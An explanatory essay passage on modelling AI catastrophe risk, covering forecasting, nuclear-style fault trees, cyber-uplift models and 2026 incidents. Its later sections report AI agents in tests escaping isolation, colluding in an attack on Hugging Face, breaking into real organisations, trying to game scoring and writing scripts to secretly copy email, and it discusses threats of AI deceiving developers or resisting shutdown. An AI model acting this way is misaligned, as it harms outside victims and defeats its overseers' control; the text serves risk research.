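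Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot make up for a missing explanation when the events being forecast are rare. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit worsens her average Brier score by 0.01<sup>3</sup>/3, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of having the better score.

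However, that number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. The number of questions needed is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.645*σ*/*d*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *d* is the better forecaster's average advantage per question and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. With different questions, *σ* is about 0.28 and *n* is about 2 trillion. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, *σ* falls to about 0.000058, and *n* is only about 80,000. Even then, 99% of the questions are useless, because the two forecasters disagree only about events with a chance below 1%. A contest made up entirely of such events would need around 800 questions.

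Organisers could plausibly run a contest of that size, using events such as bank failures or large earthquakes. It would expose people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but it would not show that someone good at forecasting earthquakes is also good at forecasting AI catastrophes. The lack of a reference class is therefore the stronger part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to choose the high end of her range.

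Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that forecasts can be useful even when there is no obvious reference class. She gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate to 70% thirteen days before the invasion, while commentators were still writing that it would not happen. One success proves little, and wars between states are much more familiar than AI catastrophes. But forecasters can build a record on shorter-range questions about AI. The virologists' test, for example, showed that most experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

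Conditional forecasts can also reveal mistakes before any of the forecast events happen. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. The sceptic would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. The sceptic would have to change at least one of them.

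Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the need for one either. Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion over five years and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If money is the only concern, the rule is worth having when

*p* × 0.5 × $1 trillion > $2 billion,

so when *p*, the chance of catastrophe over those five years, is above 0.4%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if *p* were lower than that. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander made a similar point about the authors themselves. If forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk?

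Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. That is sensible for safeguards worth having whether the estimate is 0.3% or 21.5%. More burdensome measures, such as a ban on publishing weights, may be justified at only the higher estimates. Governments would then need to know why the experts disagree, and they would learn more by asking them about the separate steps of a risk model than by asking for another overall percentage.

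## Causal models that trace the steps from an AI capability to harm

A risk model splits the probability of catastrophe into steps, so people who reject the overall estimate can find the step where they disagree. Nuclear engineers built the first large risk models of this kind in the 1970s, and several groups are now adapting their methods to AI.

### Fault trees, event trees and nuclear reactors

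In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to the smaller failures that could cause it.

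Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core (the figures are invented). Each pump fails one time in 100 when needed, so if their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Both pumps share a power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. In the fault tree, cooling fails if both pumps fail or the power fails, so the probability of cooling failure is about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, then in the event tree a burst pipe leads to a meltdown about once in 900,000 years. The power supply accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk, so engineers should add a second power supply before a third pump.

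The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and said it could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group still supported the method. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

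Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so at the study's predicted rate the chance of a meltdown by then was below 5%. But the accident also supported part of the study, which had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. At Three Mile Island, coolant had escaped through a stuck valve, and operators had made the problem worse.

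By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect about 0.75 meltdowns in that time. Instead there were three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in which five reactors melted. The actual rate was about four times the prediction if we count accidents, or seven times if we count reactors. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and did not cover designs like Chernobyl's. Even so, the prediction was within a factor of ten, which is the precision that some AI risk modelers aim for.

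Nuclear regulators also have protections besides risk models. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements for unacceptable events. AI developers can rarely guarantee that their systems meet such requirements, so an error in an AI risk model may do more damage than the same error in a nuclear one.

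### Six steps from a benchmark score to yearly damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed one of the most detailed methods for modelling AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six steps and illustrates them with cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team's example lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team kept those that were realistic, had happened often or seemed likely to get worse with AI.

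Next, the analyst breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from each successful attempt. *P* is the hardest to estimate, so the analyst splits it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. If an attacker must complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail.

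In the third step, the analyst estimates all four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The team used crime statistics, company reports and past cases, and asked a specialist to review each risk model. To test whether a review would catch mistakes, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller errors.

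The fourth step is to choose a measure of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. The analyst ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard.

Specialists then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a given level of difficulty. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to write working malware if the hardest coding task its AI could solve was a particular Cybench puzzle. Connecting the estimates for different levels of difficulty gives a curve from benchmark score to risk. The developer of a new AI system can then run the benchmark and read the risk off the curve without asking the specialists again.

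This makes the method easy to reuse, but the curve depends entirely on the specialists' judgment of what solving a puzzle implies about real attacks. For example, neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, so for steps that depend on deception, the specialists had to extrapolate from the system's skill at hacking.

In the last step, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, it picks one specialist, draws a value for every factor from that person's stated range, and multiplies the values. The results show how widely the answer could vary.

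Calculating the risk from one specialist's estimates at a time can give a very different result from averaging each factor across specialists first. Suppose one specialist expects 50 attackers with a 2% chance of success, another expects 500 with a 10% chance, and each attacker tries once a year. The first expects one successful attack a year and the second expects 50, for an average of 25.5. Averaging each factor first would give 275 attackers with a 6% chance, or 16.5 successful attacks. This estimate is lower because it leaves out the fact that the specialist who expects more attackers also expects each one to be more likely to succeed.

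### Dividing up the increase

The following example, with invented figures, shows how a few modest changes can combine into a large one.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 41% |
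| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million | 1.2 | 0.18 | 18% |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 | 0.99 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage rises 2.7-fold, from $20 million to $54 million. How much of that increase an analyst attributes to having more attackers depends on the order in which she changes the factors. Changing the number of attackers first adds $4 million (from $20 million to $24 million), while changing it last adds $9 million (from $45 million to $54 million).

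Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the four ratios add up to the logarithm of 2.7 in any order, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 2.7. SaferAI's team showed that Shapley values, the game-theory method mentioned earlier, reduce to this calculation for a product of factors.

In this example, a higher chance of success accounts for the largest share of the increase, so a defender might start by making attacks harder to complete. If most of the increase came from new attackers, the police might do more than the defender. An increase in damage per successful attack would be a reason to invest in backups.

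### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a well-resourced state stealing secrets. The scenarios also include ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sabotage of infrastructure such as power plants.

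The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. They assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Even that required 50 estimates from each person, because the risk model had ten factors and each needed a value at five levels of difficulty.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five personas, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked each persona for estimates. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

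With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for the amateurs' fraudulent emails, which depend heavily on deceiving people. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. Expected damage rose further if AI was assumed to be able to do all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts thought more frequent attacks would attract the police and require more equipment.

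In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that an AI system could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think the fall also had a statistical cause. For factors with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

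Suppose the baseline estimate of damage is most likely $5 million, with a range of $1 million to $50 million and a mean of $11.8 million. A simulated expert's estimate of the damage with AI is most likely $6 million, with a range of $3 million to $9 million and a mean of $6 million. The expected damage has nearly halved, even though the most likely damage has risen. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so some of the estimated falls in damage may be unrelated to AI's effect on attacks.

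Humans and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Errors in the separate factors can easily produce such a gap. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% lower, their product would be about a tenth as large.

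The human figure is not clearly better. It was a mean that lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated results, so fairly few very high values must have pulled it up. One specialist apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for one factor that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could do harder tasks, even though they had been told in the instructions that it could do all the easier ones too.

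Using Claude also raises a concern about circularity, because it means asking an AI system to estimate the danger of AI systems. Participants discussed this problem at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the system whose Cybench score defined the best AI available. If its estimates of its own usefulness to criminals were wrong, the same error could appear in eight of the nine scenarios.

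Murray and colleagues consider their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They suggest that comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, may be more useful. They published the numbers so that other specialists could say which ones were wrong.

Some of the numbers also describe older AI systems. The team's reference points were scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and AISI's simulated attacks showed that AI systems have since become much better at hacking. An analyst using these risk models today would need current scores on both benchmarks. The results that assume AI can do all the tasks may now be closer to reality. The curve ends at the top of the benchmark, so once a system reaches that point, the risk model would assign the same risk to any better system. Someone would then have to choose a harder benchmark and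 ask the specialists again.

The estimates also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system and that defenders do not respond. The first assumption suits a system whose weights anyone can download. For a closed system, the analyst could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the example above, safeguards that prevented three-quarters of the increase would reduce the yearly damage with AI from $54 million to $28.5 million. Leaving out the defenders' response probably makes the estimates too high, because companies can also use AI to protect themselves. However, the team expects attackers to adopt it faster.

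A more serious limitation for catastrophic risk is that the method estimates average yearly damage, which can be the same for frequent small losses and a rare disaster. Specialists' ranges reflect their uncertainty about that average, so they do not show how bad the worst year could be. Murray and colleagues say this approach probably understates the total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

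The method also requires a baseline above zero. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing plants today, multiplying the current number of attackers by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The analyst would have to estimate the new number without any past cases. Many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI also have no past cases.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, chance of success. If they are perfectly correlated, an attacker who succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them, so the chance is 50%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the risk by a factor of 16.

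Real attacks are usually somewhere in between. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

(0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.1<sup>5</sup>) / 2 ≈ 30%.

That is more than nine times the answer under independence. AI can create the same pattern. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the steps that AI helps with tend to become easier together.

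Assuming independence can instead overstate the risk when an attacker has several routes to the same goal. With five independent routes that each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 97%. If all five depend on the same weakness, the chance is only 50%. An analyst therefore cannot be sure that assuming independence is cautious, since it can either overstate or understate the risk.

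SaferAI avoids part of this problem by asking specialists how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, a careful specialist would answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the others, because an attacker who has got that far is probably skilled. Multiplying these answers gives the correct 30%. But the specialist has to work this out in her head, and if she answers 50% every time, the result is 3% again.

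The method doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although criminals are more likely to attempt an attack that usually works. Adding such links is difficult because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten factors. There is little data on most of those pairs, so a more complete model could be less reliable than a simple one.

Choosing the number of steps involves a similar compromise. Specialists find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones, and a detailed risk model shows which step to defend. But every extra step adds another guess, and specialists who answer narrow questions may have different attacks in mind. Their combined answers could then describe an attack that none of them thinks is realistic.

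### A network for deciding when a threshold has been crossed

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event has arrows from the events that influence it and a table that gives its probability for every combination of those influences. SaferAI uses a simple version to combine its estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman, Newman and others, proposes a network that includes defenders as well as attackers. It estimates whether the threat has crossed a level at which a government or developer should act, for example by pausing the release of a system.

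Suppose the level is a 3% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year. In a hypothetical causal network, that chance depends on whether AI can find new software flaws and how quickly companies fix them.

| | Slow repairs | Quick repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI can find new flaws | 10% | 2% |
| AI cannot find new flaws | 1% | 0.2% |

The analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can find new flaws and, separately, a 60% chance that repairs will be quick. Weighting the four entries by these probabilities gives an overall chance of harm of 1.9%, which is below the limit. Then a test shows that AI can find new flaws, so only the top row applies and the chance of harm rises to 5.2%. If a new law raises the chance of quick repairs to 90%, the chance of harm falls to 2.8%, just under the limit.

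The network shows how one test result changes the overall risk, and how much a defence has to improve to compensate. But these results depend on the four percentages in the table, which somebody has to supply. The number of probabilities needed also doubles with each yes-or-no influence added, so an event with three influences needs eight and one with ten needs 1,024.

A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it can represent attackers responding to a new defence but not defenders responding in turn, unless the analyst adds a separate copy of the network for each period. A single copy may be enough for a decision about one release in the next few months, but it would probably become misleading over several years of attack and defence.

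### Covering more hazards with less precision

SaferAI studied nine scenarios closely. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover as many hazards as possible and accept a rough estimate for each. They argue that a mediocre answer to an important question can be more useful than an excellent answer to a less important one.

Their method sorts the sources of risk into an AI system's capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its affordances (the tools, access and settings that let it act) and the parts of society it can affect. The assessor takes one item at a time and asks what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. For example, she might imagine that the system became much better at long-term planning while its knowledge of chemistry stayed fixed. This can reveal dangers that are not on a list of familiar threats.

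She also considers harm from both success and failure. A system could succeed at something its developer never wanted, fail at something the developer did want, or do both, for instance by skilfully carrying out a plan after misunderstanding the safety instructions. Wisakanto and colleagues expect successes to cause the larger harms, and consider those harms harder to test for because no list of known errors would include them.

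To estimate how likely a harm is, the assessor uses a formula that Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

The assessor chooses a band for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose the three bands are 10% to 100%, 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the three probabilities could then give anything from one in a million to one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, and each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the product lies in a narrower range, whose top is about 46 times its bottom. Each band spans only a factor of ten, so an assessor who places the product in a single band must be using additional judgement.

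This approach is most useful for finding hazards and recording the reasons for each estimate. A reviewer can see which assumption led to a high rating and dispute it. The bands are too wide to show whether a new filter has cut a risk by a third, whereas SaferAI's method is at least meant to detect a change of that size.

### Loss of control by 2070

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It lists six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers or prevents them from shutting it down, and two or three barriers against each. The input probabilities come from published surveys, books and papers, so they are mostly other people's guesses, and the detailed calculation adds little to them.

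The calculation multiplies the chance of each threat by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds up the results. If each threat has a 17% chance of arising and faces three barriers that each fail half the time, one threat contributes 0.17 × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.1%, and six such threats contribute about 13%. The total rises to 35% if each barrier fails 70% of the time, and falls to less than 3% if each fails 30% of the time. The preprint's ranges for these barriers typically run from 30% to 80%.

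The published interval is much narrower because the simulation draws every input independently. In most runs, some inputs are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. But if experts are generally too worried about AI, or not worried enough, nearly all the inputs will be wrong in the same direction. When the preprint sets the starting probabilities of all six threats to their lowest values, the total falls to 8.2%, and at their highest values it is 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

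The barriers are not independent either. Limits on computing power are a barrier against three of the threats, and so are techniques for keeping an AI system's goals in line with its developers' intentions. If those techniques failed against one threat, they would probably fail against the others.

The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people do lose control, and concludes that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases. Its formula doesn't support this because it multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The 1.85 therefore already includes the chance that people keep control. Dividing by 12.8% to remove that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the scores of six consequences.

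The preprint presents the agreement between its 12.8% estimate and experts' own forecasts as somewhat reassuring, but some agreement was likely because experts' forecasts also supplied the inputs. The most useful result is that the total depended far more on the starting probabilities of the threats than on any group of barriers, so better evidence about those probabilities would improve the estimate most.

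### Several rough models instead of one

The workshop participants thought researchers should expect to use several risk models, partly because different models suit different decisions. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. A company choosing between safeguards needs to know how each one interrupts an attack, and can manage with a less accurate estimate of the total risk.

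SaferAI's nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, so they give a lower bound, as the participants said of incomplete risk models. The team often had to narrow a scenario to make the estimates more accurate, which left more of the risk outside it. There is no accepted test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

Comparing several risk models can show which conclusions depend on one team's assumptions. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists combine predictions from different models, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate in the past. AI risk models have no track record of predicting catastrophes, so their users would have to choose the weights by judgement. They can still look for conclusions on which the models agree.

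Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models may produce the same ranking even when their totals differ greatly. Suppose one team estimates $20 million of damage a year and another estimates $200 million. Both think that safeguard A would prevent half of the damage, safeguard B 30% and safeguard C 10%. A company can conclude that A is the most effective. But if A costs $15 million a year, it is worth buying only if the second team is right, because the first team expects it to save $10 million a year.

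Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence if they used the same benchmarks, specialists or simulated experts. The teams would learn more by building their risk models separately and comparing them only at the end.

Cyberattacks happen often enough that models of their risk can also be checked against recorded losses. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses do not visibly rise, the modelers should re-examine their estimates. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" would be much harder to prove wrong.

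## What recorded incidents reveal about the rate of failure

Analysts can use recorded losses to check whether a model of common cyberattacks is roughly right, but a disaster that has not happened has no losses to compare with a model's estimates. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with meltdowns, and they partly overcome it by studying near misses. AI systems produced many near misses in 2026.

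### How nuclear regulators use near misses

In the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to look for precursors, which are events that would have severely damaged a reactor's core if more equipment had failed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces the idea to the Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study.

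NRC staff read inspection reports and the event reports that plant operators file. They match the failures in each event to accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the chance that the rest of a sequence would have followed (NRC, 1999). An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. Broken equipment can count even if nothing else goes wrong. The NRC then calculates how much the failure raised the chance of core damage while the equipment was out of order.

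To estimate the rate of meltdowns, an analyst adds up these chances and divides by the exposure, *T*, the total time the reactors ran:

rate ≈ (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *T*.

Suppose 50 reactors run for ten years, or 500 reactor-years, without a meltdown. The figures are invented.

| Type of precursor | Number | Chance that each would have become a meltdown | Sum of chances |
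|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Serious | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Very serious | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| All | 25 | | 0.0242 |

Dividing 0.0242 by 500 gives about one meltdown in 21,000 reactor-years. The 3/*n* bound, which uses only the absence of meltdowns, puts the rate below about one in 170. The extra precision comes from the risk model, so the estimate is only as good as that model. If the engineers had given the very serious event a chance of 1 in 500, the estimate would have fallen to one in 81,000.

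The programme mainly estimates the risk from all American plants together, because a single plant has too few precursors. The NRC also uses it to follow trends and to partly check whether its risk models identify the right accidents as most likely.

### The incidents of 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI started a test of hacking skill that launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working through a task with software tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study conducted on behalf of METR, examines what happened next. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 contacted one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

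The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, while OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four runs affected the same organisation and the other two affected one each, making three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring that it uses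 in public products. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model's malicious software ran on 15 outside computers.

The third case came from a government laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm.

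In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give the state details of all of them. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

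### Three very different rates

Dividing the failures by the trials gives a rate for each of the three July disclosures.

| Tests | Failures | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 700 agents in the attack | tens of thousands of agents | up to a few per cent |
| Anthropic | 6 runs with a break-in | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8.2% |

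AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although Anthropic's models caused most of the failures in AISI's test. AISI counted unsuccessful attempts too, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. AISI also ran one hard challenge with the internet open, whereas Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test. Such a rate describes a particular model in a particular test, and it can change enormously if either changes.

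Even within AISI's test, the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. Someone planning to use Mythos 5 in similar conditions should therefore start from 21% rather than the overall average of 8%.

The usual 95% confidence interval for 10 failures in 122 runs is 4% to 15%, and for Mythos 5 alone it is 10% to 36%. Both are too narrow because the formula assumes that runs don't affect each other. AISI found that later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single connected effort.

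The problem is worse in OpenAI's case. Hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading one another's messages, so their actions were far from 700 separate failures. An analyst could reasonably count one failure in one large experiment, which provides very little evidence of how often such experiments go wrong. Anthropic's three incidents involved different challenges and different models, so it makes more sense to treat them as separate. Three events in 141,006 runs give an interval for the failure rate from about 1 in 228,000 runs to 1 in 16,000.

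### Failures that nobody counted

Anthropic knew of no such break-ins on 22 July. It began a review the next day, and this was how it found all three incidents by the end of 24 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

Outsiders have found some incidents before the developer disclosed them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

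Public tallies differ because they cover different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. The AI security company Manifold Security listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* refers to "hundreds" of corporate and government systems breached in 2026. If California's figure is correct, OpenAI's private list alone had more incidents than Manifold found for the whole industry, though the two may define an incident differently.

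The definition of an incident matters most for the mildest cases. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported OpenAI's 18 November disclosure that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but had never run them. This would belong on a list of warning signs but not on a list of harmful actions.

Manifold found that companies disclosed incidents a median of 70 days after they began, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. If that continues, about half the incidents from ten weeks ago are still missing from any public list, and a chart of incidents by month will always seem to show a recent improvement. The true delay is probably longer, since the median leaves out incidents that are still secret. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and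 version.

Databases built from news reports add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose descriptions are labelled as AI-generated. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September but describes events that took place between April and July. An analyst who counted entries by date would put those events in the wrong months. These databases also depend on journalists, who are more likely to report a failure at a famous company than the same failure at an obscure one.

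People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, IBTimes UK reported. Even when an AI system is clearly involved, the victim may not know which one. In October, about 40 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another company's experiment. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, says the experimenters identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

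### The chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose an analyst applies the nuclear formula anyway to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which California defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. She treats the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's one as five precursors in one year. For the industry as a whole, the exposure is one year, so she doesn't need to know how many people use AI.

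With five incidents a year, if each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimate would be 5 × 0.01, or about 1 in 20 a year. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be 1 in 20,000. Uncertainty about the chance of escalation therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000. Missing incidents matter much less, since counting 80 equally dangerous incidents instead of five would raise it only 16-fold.

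Nuclear engineers can estimate that chance because they know which barriers remain after a failure and have records of how often each one works. Jackson and colleagues point out that this approach depends on identifying most kinds of failure in advance, which engineers cannot do for a general-purpose AI system. In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. A catastrophe would have required a different aim or a much more sensitive target, and no accepted risk model gives a probability for either.

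AISI's most serious incident is easier to analyse because a known barrier stopped it. Researchers could estimate how often that barrier fails by sending harmless imitations of the malicious code to volunteers who maintain software projects and measuring how often they accept them. Researchers would still need to know how widely the real code would have spread and how much damage it would have done.

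The chance of escalation also depends on what the agents can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not give a probability. If he is right, an incident in 2027 could be a much more serious precursor than the same incident in 2026, and averaging the two years would hide the change.

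### From tests to ordinary use

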